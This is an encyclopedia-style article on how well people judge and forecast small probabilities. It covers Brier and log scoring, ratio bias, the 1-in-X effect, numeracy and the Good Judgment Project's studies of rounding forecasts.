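# Human ability to distinguish small probabilities and forecast rare events

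## What a small probability claims and how it is scored

Probability forecasting means assigning a number between 0% and 100% to an uncertain event, such as a war, a bank failure or rain tomorrow. Rare events are those with a probability below roughly 5%. Insurers, engineers and intelligence services all need estimates for such events, and where nobody has a long record to count from, they rely on human judgment. The question is whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and whether anyone should trust their forecasts of rare events.

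Researchers give three broad answers. One is that small judged probabilities carry little information, because people have only a rough sense that something is unlikely and the exact low number they pick is mostly noise. Another is that skilled forecasters make fine distinctions, and rounding their numbers makes their forecasts less accurate. The third is that no forecasting record can show whether a forecaster is right about rare events, however skilled she is at forecasting other things. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about estimates of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. These answers are partly compatible. Someone could accept that good forecasters can tell 20% from 25% and still doubt that they can tell 1% from 0.1%, or that we could ever find out whether they can.

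### From 1% to 0.1%

A 1% chance of a disaster carries ten times the expected harm of a 0.1% chance, though the two are only 0.9 percentage points apart. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 10,000 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%, so a government that pays a fixed sum per expected death prevented should pay ten times as much to remove the 1% risk. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculate in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with the years independent of one another, amounts to a 63.4% chance over a century. The same calculation for 0.1% a year gives about 9.5%.

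Odds show the ratio more clearly than percentages do. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99, and a 0.1% chance has odds of 1 to 999. Log-odds, or logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero for a probability of 50%, about −4.6 for 1% and about −6.9 for 0.1%.

This scale is useful because Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies odds. To move from 0.1% to 1%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Evidence of that strength would also move her from 50% to 91%, so saying that something has a 1% chance rather than a 0.1% chance is a fairly strong claim. Moving from 50% to 50.9%, which is also a rise of 0.9 percentage points, takes almost no evidence.

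Sometimes a small probability is just a count. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the annual risk of death in the United States at 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. These figures are base rates, or how often events of a given kind happen. Nobody has a count for a war with North Korea, and although it can usually be placed in some broader class of events, people will disagree about which one. A probability for such a war is therefore a belief, and the only way to check it is to collect many such beliefs and compare them with what happens.

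### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be right in two senses. She is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in a hundred of the events she gives a 1% chance happen. She discriminates if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

Suppose a forecaster faces 2,000 questions. Half are about events with a 1% chance and half about events with a 0.1% chance, but she doesn't know which are which. About eleven of the events will happen, ten from the first group and one from the second, so the base rate is 0.55%. If she answers 0.55% to every question, her calibration is excellent, but she has no discrimination because her forecasts don't separate the more likely events from the less likely ones. Another forecaster who said 2% for every event that later happened and 1% for every other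 event would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, since the events she gave a 2% chance would happen every time.

For small probabilities, discrimination is harder to achieve than calibration. Anyone with a table of past frequencies can be calibrated, but telling 1% events from 0.1% events takes knowledge of the individual cases.

### Tournaments

Most of the evidence on skilled forecasters comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions with probabilities and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events, such as who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, the team of Mellers and colleagues, won every year. Its thousands of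 volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

At the end of each year, the project selected its most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them to work together in elite teams. They stayed accurate the next year, when their scores should have fallen back toward the average if they had been due to luck. The term now also covers people selected in the same way from later tournaments.

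The format has since spread to longer-range dangers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Two ways of keeping score

IARPA scored its tournaments with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all forecasts is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Someone who gave Bashar al-Assad a 40% chance of losing power in Syria by the end of 2016 would score 0.4², or 0.16, because he stayed, and would have scored 0.36 had he gone. (Some authors add the squared gap for "he stays" to the squared gap for "he goes", which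 doubles every number.)

Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. If the organisers scored the plain gap instead, anyone who believed the probability was below 50% would do best to report 0%, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A forecaster who believed 1% and another who believed 0.1% would therefore both do best to report zero.

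Whether a scoring rule is proper doesn't determine how much it rewards accuracy. Let the true chance be p and the forecast f. The expected Brier score is p(1−f)² + (1−p)f², which equals p(1−p) + (f−p)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for the forecaster's error. That penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081, whether she forecasts 1% when the true chance is 0.1% or 0.1% when the true chance is 1%.

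The usual alternative is the log score: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Again lower is better, although some sites flip the sign. It has a simple meaning, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) spells out. If the events are independent, adding up a forecaster's log scores amounts to asking how probable she said the whole run of actual outcomes was. A forecaster who said 1% loses 4.6 if the event happens, and one who said 0.1% loses 6.9. If it does not happen they lose about 0.010 and 0.001. Weighting these by the true chances gives the expected cost of each error:

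| True chance | Forecast | Expected extra Brier loss | Expected extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes confusing a probability of 0.1% with one of 1% exactly as much as mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 50.9% of the time. The log score penalizes the tenfold error about 40 times as much as the coin error if the forecast was too high, and nearly 90 times as much if it was too low. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the general rule for small errors. For an error of a given number of percentage points, the Brier penalty is the same at every probability, while the log penalty is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

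### What a Brier tournament rewards

A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore barely rewards accuracy in the tails. Correcting a 1% forecast that ought to be 0.1% improves the expected score on that question by 0.000081. Moving a forecast from 60% to 61% on an event whose true chance is 70% improves it by 0.0019, over twenty times as much. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters averaged 0.093 and trained teams 0.136, a gap hundreds of times larger than the gain from the tail correction. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question set on which its writer beat the crowd on most of the low probabilities but did badly on one middling question, which explained most of the difference in the scores.

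Discrimination also has little effect on the Brier score in the earlier example of 2,000 questions. A forecaster who answers 0.55% to every question has an expected Brier score of 0.00547. One who correctly sorts all 2,000 into 1% and 0.1% gets 0.00545, which is less than half a percent better even though she knows the true probability of every event. Her expected log score is about 6% better.

Both Brier figures look excellent beside the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%, but only because the events are rare. One remedy, used in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), is to divide a forecaster's score by that of a naive forecaster who always states the base rate. When the base rate is 0.1%, a forecaster who always says 1% does 8% worse than the naive forecaster by the Brier score and 85% worse by the log score. This helps when every question is about a rare event. In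 a tournament that also includes questions with probabilities near 50%, those questions will still dominate the overall score.

The Brier score can also favour a forecast of zero for an event that is possible. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and shows that a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, state the general result that for any event with a true chance below one half, zero beats every forecast more than twice the true chance. They use 0.1% as their example because it resembles the chance that modellers estimated for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck there. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood,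 which for yes-or-no events is equivalent to the log score. He admits that his argument rests on intuition, since the Brier score does what its formula requires. The intuition seems right for readers of risk estimates, since a forecast of zero gives people no reason to take precautions.

The log score also has critics. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) showed that only Brier-type rules satisfy four desirable properties. Defenders of these rules object that the log score gives too much weight to tiny differences between tiny probabilities, and that one confident miss can permanently ruin a forecaster's score. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, still uses log scores because it wants to forecast consequential tail events.

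Changing the scoring rule does not remove luck. When the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% will score about 0.009 worse than a rival who correctly says 0.1% in 999 cases out of 1,000, and 2.3 better in the remaining case. A short record therefore depends mostly on whether the rare event happened, and it takes a very large number of forecasts to even this out.

### Three possible failures

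When somebody handles a small probability badly, the fault may lie in the belief, in the number or in the choice.

A person may accurately report a belief that is wrong, such as that a 1% yearly risk is also a 1% risk over a century.

The number may also misreport the forecaster's belief. Tetlock and colleagues describe random variation in how people turn vague hunches, such as a sense that a regime is aggressive, into probabilities. Incentives can distort the number too. MacKay recalls leading a football prediction contest at his university with a few games to go, and submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to protect his lead.

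Even when the belief and the number are both sound, the person making the decision may ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that it takes a lot of quantitative training to use very small numbers in a decision without treating them all as "insignificantly small". An official who dismisses them all this way will respond to 1% and 0.1% alike, however good the forecaster is.

Forecasting tournaments and studies of people's choices detect different failures. A tournament scores only the reported number, so a forecaster who believes 0.1% but writes 1% gets the same score as one who believes 1% and writes it. Tournaments also don't record what anyone later does with the forecast. Studies of choices do record what people do, but it is hard to infer beliefs from choices. A homeowner who buys no flood insurance may think a flood is impossible, or may think it has a 1% chance and not care.

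## The case that people cannot tell small probabilities apart

Psychologists who doubt that people's estimates of small probabilities carry much information start from how people react to probabilities that others have calculated. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) list a "failure to differentiate among probabilities" as a common fault in decisions about unlikely but severe losses.

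People often don't ask about probability. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huber, Wider and Huber had participants evaluate risky business decisions, and only 22% sought out the probabilities. Another group received exact probabilities, and fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when they talked through their reasoning.

Lack of practice probably explains part of this. A household that lives beside a river for ten years without a flood has learned very little about whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.1%, because ten dry years are likely either way, with a 90% chance at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. The feedback people get can also mislead them. In an earthquake simulation by Meyer and Hutchinson, some participants could only buy protection that barely worked. They kept seeing damage, concluded that they had spent too little, and spent more. Others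 had effective protection, saw little damage, decided that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and spent too little.

These people were reacting to risks, whereas a forecaster has to put a number on one. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a forecaster picks a number to match her sense of how unlikely an event is. If 1% and 0.1% feel equally unlikely to her when she reads them, she can't use that sense to choose between them. And if the wording of a probability changes how large it feels, the wording will also affect the number she picks.

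### Ratio bias

The best-known experiments used jelly beans. Kirkpatrick and Epstein (1992) let people choose which of two bowls to draw from, with a prize for a red bean. The small bowl held 1 red bean among 10, and the large bowl held 10 among 100. Both gave a 10% chance of winning, but people tended to prefer the large bowl. Psychologists call this ratio bias, the tendency to see a chance as better when the same ratio comes in larger numbers.

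In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) had students choose between two bowls and paid them a dollar for every red bean they drew. The small bowl held 1 red bean in 10, and the large bowl offered worse odds. When the large bowl held 9 red beans in 100, 61% of students preferred it, and when it held 7, 40% still did, according to *Innumeracy and incentives*, which reports a later experiment of the same kind. The students said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans in the bowl.

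This result is better evidence that people don't always act on probabilities they understand than that they can't tell a 7% chance from a 10% chance. These students knew which chance was higher and said so, but chose the lower one anyway.

The mistake also cost students little, since with a dollar at stake, choosing the worse bowl lost them an average of one cent per draw in the 9-bean version and three cents in the 7-bean version. *Innumeracy and incentives* varied the money on offer and found that people chose the worse bowl less often when a good choice paid more. A third of the errors also disappeared when the gap between the bowls' chances of winning grew from one percentage point to three. In these experiments, the better bowl's chance of winning was always less than one and a half times the worse bowl's, whereas a forecaster who confuses 1% with 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten.

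### Denominator neglect

The usual explanation of ratio bias is denominator neglect, in which people focus on the number of winning or losing cases and give too little weight to the total they come from. If this is right, the error should also appear outside games.

Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death. Each participant saw an estimate of how many people die from each cause, which Yamagishi took from an earlier study of lay people's guesses. For cancer, one version gave 1,286 deaths in every 10,000 people and another gave 24.14 in every 100. Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read 1,286 in 10,000, although that is little more than half the other rate. They made this error when judging the size of a risk, rather than when choosing a bowl for fun.

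Professionals are susceptible to wording too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose job includes judging whether a patient with a mental disorder is likely to harm someone after leaving hospital. Clinicians who read that a patient's risk was "2 out of 10" thought him much more dangerous than those who read "20%". When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when told that he had a 20% chance of doing so.

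Denominator neglect doesn't explain this result well, because "20%" and "20 out of 100" have the same numerator and denominator. Slovic and colleagues attribute it to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. A reader of "20 out of 100" pictures twenty violent men, while a reader of "20%" pictures one man who will probably do nothing. Monahan and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating Violence Risk*, describe the same idea in terms of how easily people can visualise the two formats.

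All the probabilities so far lie between 7% and 25%. Events this likely are rare only in a loose sense, and applying the results to a 1% or 0.1% chance requires some extrapolation.

### "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000"

Pighin and colleagues (2011) tested smaller probabilities in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, comparing "1 in 200" with "5 in 1,000", both 0.5%. Across seven experiments, people found the "1 in X" version larger and more alarming. A verbal analogy didn't help, but an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones marked, made the difference disappear. The "1 in X" format matters in practice because about 80% of British family doctors in one survey preferred it for telling parents about prenatal risks.

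This result is the opposite of ratio bias. Someone who looked mainly at the number of cases should find 5 in 1,000 worse than 1 in 200, just as the students preferred 7 red beans to 1. Ignoring denominators therefore can't explain both findings. They are alike only in that the impression a probability makes depends on how it is written.

The "1 in X" effect also turned out to be smaller than it first appeared. Three of five replications with larger samples found no statistically significant difference. A later set of experiments found a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which had a small effect on decisions. Pighin and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the size of the effect varies between studies, but point out that it has recurred across populations, languages and outcomes.

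In *1-in-X bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) asked 975 adults to assess the risk of catching a disease, given either as "1 in X", such as 1 in 12, or as an equivalent ratio, such as 3 in 36. The "1 in X" version raised answers by about 0.6 of a standard deviation when people answered on a scale of words, but by only about 0.2 when they answered with numbers. So the format affects how large a risk seems more than it affects the number people report. People who answered with numbers also overestimated the risk in both formats, even though the experimenters had just told them what it was. This fits a general tendency for people to judge small probabilities as closer to the middle of the scale than they are.

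Nobody has a good explanation for the 1-in-X effect yet. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, tested whether "1 in X" brings examples to mind more easily. People found the format easier to visualise and said that examples came more readily, but they took just as long to recall them. It also made no difference whether the disease was COVID-19 or the much more obscure anaplasma.

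### Risks that differ by factors of ten

The experiments so far test whether changing the wording changes people's impression of a probability. A test of whether people notice a large change in the probability itself is more relevant to whether they can tell 1% from 0.1%. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) ran such a test in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, using descriptions of a chemical plant that might have a serious accident.

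Each participant saw a single probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The average insurance premium people were willing to pay was about the same in all three groups. If premiums had been proportional to the risk, the first group would have offered a hundred times as much as the last. The result was much the same with larger risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000 (about 0.15%, 0.016% and 0.0015%). The findings for these larger risks are the best evidence the sceptics have.

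The participants probably knew that 1 in 100,000 is larger than 1 in 10 million, as most educated adults do. Their difficulty was that each of them saw only one figure, with nothing to show whether it was high or low for a chemical plant. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman explain the result through what the psychologist Christopher Hsee calls evaluability, meaning how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* explains that people who see one option by itself often lack the knowledge to judge it, and that a second option gives them a reference point.

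A few extra statistics were not enough to restore sensitivity. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman found that people needed fairly rich context, in particular comparison scenarios with known probabilities that evoked their own feelings of risk. Car accidents worked because a driver has some sense of how worried to be about a dangerous road. If she learns the chance of a fatal crash there, she can judge whether the plant is more or less risky.

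Another remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. A manager who hears that a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake each year may do nothing, but Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report that managers take the risk much more seriously when they hear that it is 1 in 4 over the plant's 25-year life. (The exact figure is about 22% if the years are independent.) People are also more willing to wear a seatbelt when told that their chance of a serious accident is one in three over 50 years of driving than when told that it is 0.00001 per trip. This helps people to act, but it also supports the sceptics' case, because it works by replacing a small probability with a medium-sized one.

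Side-by-side comparison doesn't remove the insensitivity entirely. Jones-Lee and colleagues (1995) asked the same people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a serious road injury by 4 in 100,000 and by 12 in 100,000. People offered about 20% more for the larger reduction, although it was three times as valuable. In a survey about contaminants in drinking water, however, the amounts people would pay did depend on the level of risk. Its designers took unusual care to explain low risks of different sizes and gave each respondent one level at random.

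But these are choices, and a person who knows that 12 is three times 4 may still have only a fixed sum to spend on road safety. For an individual, treating a risk of 1 in 100,000 like one of 1 in a million may even be sensible, since neither deserves much attention. A regulator responsible for 200 million people can't treat them alike, because the first risk means 2,000 casualties and the second means 200.

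### Numeracy

People also differ widely in how well they handle such figures. Psychologists call this skill numeracy and measure it with short tests of arithmetic about chance. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (1997) used three questions in *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*. In the hardest, women had to convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car in a sweepstake into the percentage of tickets that win one. About a fifth of them gave the right answer, 0.1%.

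Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) added eight questions in *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples*. For one of them, participants had to work out how many people out of 10,000 would catch an infection if the chance of catching it was 0.0005. The participants were mostly well educated, yet between 16% and 20% got the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk.

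Failures like these would damage a forecast even if the forecaster had excellent judgment. Someone who rightly thinks that an event happens about once in a thousand cases, but can't turn this into a percentage, may well write 1%, which is ten times too high.

Less numerate people tend to be more prone to some of the effects described above. Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, divided participants by their scores on the longer test and gave them the jelly bean choice. A third of the less numerate chose the bowl with 9 red beans in 100 over the one with 1 in 10, compared with only 5% of the more numerate. The less numerate also rated a psychiatric patient as more dangerous when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than when they read "10%", while the more numerate gave about the same rating in both cases. The samples were small and consisted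 of students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the groups is large.

Numeracy made no difference to how strongly people reacted to the "1 in X" format in the five replications of that effect. Still, the jelly-bean results are a reason not to apply findings about the average person to forecasters, most of whom chose to make numerical estimates in their free time.

### Reading a probability and producing one

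Forecasters sometimes judge a small probability by how unlikely it feels, as the sceptical argument assumed, but they can also calculate one from past cases. A forecaster who wants the chance of a coup in a given country next year can count the coups in similar countries over the past fifty years. If she finds 3 in 1,000 country-years, she can write 0.3% without any feeling for how unlikely that is, then adjust it for what is unusual about the country. A participant who reads that an imaginary plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident has nothing to calculate and can report only her reaction. The forecaster is more like the people whom Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman supplied with comparisons, who could tell small risks apart.

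Most of the experiments also asked participants for only one or a few judgments, and never told them how they had done. Some evidence suggests that repetition helps. *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing* used a card game in which turning over a card can bring a gain or a loss. People paid more attention to the probability of a loss when they decided card by card than when they decided in advance how many cards to turn. This remained true when the experimenters held back the results until later, so immediate feedback can't be the whole reason. A series of decisions with changing probabilities may make people notice the probabilities, as Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz had suggested. A forecasting tournament is a very long series of this kind, and it does give feedback, though little of it for rare events.

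The sceptics have one good reply, from a study of clinicians. In another part of their work, Slovic and colleagues gave psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases and asked them to estimate the chance that each patient would harm someone within six months of discharge. Clinicians whose answer scale had finer divisions among the small probabilities gave lower estimates than those who used the ordinary scale. Instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove the difference. This suggests that the experts' estimates were not very firm, since the layout of the answer scale could change them.

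How much this matters depends on what the number is for. A scale that lowers every answer spoils calibration, but it can still give the most dangerous patients the highest figures. When it does, a hospital can use the answers to decide which patients to watch. The problem is much more serious for anyone who needs the absolute chance of a single event, because a ranking doesn't provide it. Surveys about human extinction have found that people's answers shift a great deal depending on whether they reply in percentages or in odds.

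## The case that skilled forecasters make fine distinctions

Tetlock, Mellers, Friedman and their colleagues in the Good Judgment Project argue that even small differences between skilled forecasters' probabilities carry information, so rounding the probabilities makes them less accurate. Their main evidence is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015.

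They were arguing against a common view among intelligence officials. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". US intelligence agencies mostly express probabilities in words, and since 2015 their official guidance has divided the scale into seven terms. "Remote" covers chances up to 5%, "very unlikely" runs from 5% to 20%, "unlikely" from 20% to 45% and "even chance" from 45% to 55%, and three matching terms cover the rest. If Lowenthal is right, an analyst who replaces her number with one of these terms loses nothing. Her forecasts might even improve, since a vague term can moderate an estimate that is too close to 0% or 100%.

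### The rounding test

Friedman and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, rounded them, and scored them again. To round, they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. They used two bins to represent phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is more likely than not, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried seven equal bins, from an older official guideline, and the seven unequal bins of the 2015 terms.

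Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 2% chance and no coup happens. Her Brier score is 0.02², or 0.0004. The lowest of seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14.3%, so rounding to its midpoint turns her 2% into 7.1% and her score into 0.0051, almost thirteen times as large. With three bins her forecast becomes 16.7% and her score 0.028, and with two bins they become 25% and 0.0625. Rounding to the official terms raises her score much less, to 0.0006, because "remote" has a midpoint of about 2.5%. If the coup had happened, rounding to seven equal bins would have improved her score from 0.960 to 0.862.

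The test favors words by assuming that the reader knows exactly which range each word covers, which real readers often don't. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

For each question, Friedman and colleagues averaged the scores of everyone in a group and calculated the percentage by which rounding changed that average. They then took the mean and median of these changes across all questions. Treating the question as the unit of analysis reduces 888,328 observations to 380, but it is the right choice, because a thousand people who expect the same candidate to win an election will all be right or all be wrong.

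| Group | Average Brier score | Seven official terms | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The last four columns give the mean worsening of the Brier score, with the median in brackets. Every group lost accuracy under every scheme, and better groups lost more. We should expect this if the digits carry information, since someone whose second digit is noise loses little accuracy by dropping it.

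The superforecasters' results refute Lowenthal's scepticism, but he is nearly right about untrained people working alone. Replacing their percentages with the seven official terms reduced their accuracy by half a percent, which is statistically significant but hardly enough to justify a change of policy.

### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The 562% in the table is an average of percentage changes on separate questions, which gives enormous weight to questions on which the superforecasters were nearly certain and right. It can't be the change in their overall score. After rounding to two bins, every forecast is 25% or 75%, so the worst possible score is 0.5625. A 562% rise from 0.093 would give about 0.62, which is above that maximum.

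If 100 events each have a true chance of 2%, about 98 of them won't happen. For a group that forecasts 2% for all of them, rounding to 7.1% makes the Brier score 1,176% worse on each event that doesn't happen and 10% better on each one that does. These changes average about 1,150% worse, but the group's overall Brier score rises only from 0.0196 to 0.0222, or by 13%.

Medians reduce the effect of outliers, but they can also mislead when events are rare. An overconfident forecaster might say 1% for events that happen 5% of the time. Rounding her forecasts up to 7.1% would bring them closer to the true rate and improve her expected score. But it would worsen her score on the 95 questions out of 100 where the event doesn't happen, so the median change in score would make her overconfidence look like valuable precision.

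Friedman and colleagues also tested whether rounding raised the average Brier score itself, a comparison that has neither problem. The superforecasters' losses were statistically significant under all four rounding schemes. So superforecasters' numbers contain information that a seven-word scale would lose, though the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much.

Replacing forecasts with bin midpoints may also overstate the value of fine distinctions. If superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest bin cluster near zero, moving them all to 7.1% makes them too high on average, and part of the loss would come from that shift rather than from erasing distinctions within the bin. In an earlier draft of the work, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) instead replaced each forecast with the average forecast in its bin. The losses shrank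 for most groups but remained significant. This result, which appeared only in a footnote, is better evidence of fine distinctions than the main result.

### The low end of the scale

Friedman and colleagues say their findings don't depend on extreme forecasts. They divided the forecasts among the seven equal bins and measured how much accuracy was lost to rounding in each. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every bin. Their average loss was 1.8% for forecasts around 50%, 7.0% for forecasts between 29% and 42%, and 16.2% for forecasts between 15% and 28%. For forecasts up to 14%, the lowest bin, the average loss was 85.8% and the median was 32.2%.

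The other forecasters did less well in the lowest bin. Across all forecasters, rounding forecasts in that bin made the average score 3.4% worse but improved the median question by 0.5%. By the log score, rounding helped by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Many people had apparently gone too close to zero, and replacing their forecasts with 7.1% protected them from the log score's heavy penalty for confident misses. For superforecasters, rounding in this bin caused an average loss of 70.4% by the log score. This was their only average loss by that score that was not statistically significant, although the median loss was significant.

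A bin that stretches to 14% is also too wide to settle much about rare events. The 2015 draft, which used 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, gives results for the official "remote" bin, which ends at 5%. Rounding everyone's forecasts to the midpoint of this bin improved the score by 2.2% on average and by 3.6% at the median. Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by 27% on average but by only 0.4% at the median, and neither figure was marked as significant. On a typical question, then, superforecasters scored almost the same whether they said 1%, 4% or simply "remote". Friedman and colleagues comment that the narrow bins at the two ends removed the rounding errors and even improved many estimates by guarding against overconfidence.

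This is the closest the project came to testing small probabilities, and it provides very little support for the view that skilled forecasters make fine distinctions. It doesn't refute that view either, because the Brier score differs only slightly between forecasts of 1% and 4%, so a real ability to tell them apart could easily go undetected.

Some near-zero forecasts are also easy. If a question asks whether a president will leave office by Friday and it is already Wednesday, anyone can say 1%. Friedman and colleagues called such forecasts "lay-ups", after the easiest shot in basketball, and in the draft defined them as forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of the question's closing. Removing them lowered superforecasters' average loss under seven equal bins from 37.7% to 22.3%, and their median loss from 9.9% to 7.6%. So lay-ups inflated the result without creating it. (The draft's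 figures differ slightly from the article's because it had fewer questions.)

How far ahead forecasts were made mattered more. For forecasts made at least 83 days before closing, superforecasters' average loss was 10.3% and their median loss 5.6% under seven equal bins, while both were 1.3% under the official terms. Superforecasters could still make finer distinctions three months ahead than seven terms allow, but the benefit was far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

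### Who benefits from precision

To compare individuals, Friedman and colleagues rounded each person's forecasts into more and more bins until they could no longer detect a loss at the median. That number of bins roughly measures how many distinctions that person could reliably make. It averaged 11.3 for superforecasters, and 3.8 across all forecasters in the draft. Individuals varied a lot, and the standard deviation among superforecasters was 5.6 bins.

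Accuracy strongly predicted how many bins a forecaster could use. In the article's analysis, a Brier score one standard deviation better than average went with about 1.7 more bins. This link isn't automatic, since someone could be good at separating likely events from unlikely ones without making finer distinctions within each group. Being a superforecaster added another six or seven bins. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning added about 0.65 of a bin, and working in a team added about half a bin. The project had assigned both training and teamwork at random, so these small effects are probably real.

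People who answered more questions also scored higher, by about one bin for each standard deviation. Some of this may be practice, but a larger set of forecasts also makes a small loss easier to detect, and Friedman and colleagues admit that they can't separate the two. This is a weakness in the measure, because with enough forecasts almost any informative forecaster would score higher. The figure of 11.3 is therefore better read as the number of distinctions the data could confirm than as the number a superforecaster makes.

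Education, numeracy and tests of reasoning style made no significant difference. The numeracy result is surprising given the experiments in which people with poor numeracy fell for the jelly-bean bowl. This may be partly because the analysis held accuracy constant. Mellers and colleagues report that more numerate people made better forecasts, so if numeracy helps people draw finer distinctions by making them more accurate, that benefit would appear as an effect of accuracy. But even without this adjustment, the correlation between numeracy and the number of bins was only 0.08 in the draft. The volunteers were also highly educated. More than half had postgraduate training, and probably few struggled to turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage, so the result may not hold for the general public.

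### Rounding habits

Forecasters could use any whole percentage, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. Only about a quarter were numbers like 3% or 62%.

Mellers and colleagues counted how many different numbers each forecaster used in a year, and the average rose from 22 in the second year of the tournament to 30 in the third and fourth. A person who sticks to multiples of five has 21 numbers available. In the second year, more than half of the forecasters used other numbers in fewer than one in ten of their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues note in their draft that forecasters were especially willing to use fine numbers close to zero, which suggests that they felt the difference between 1% and 5% to be larger than the difference between 51% and 55%.

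A forecaster who writes 37% rather than 40% may not have a reason for the difference. After controlling for accuracy and effort, the article found that people who avoided multiples of ten did not benefit significantly more from precision than others did.

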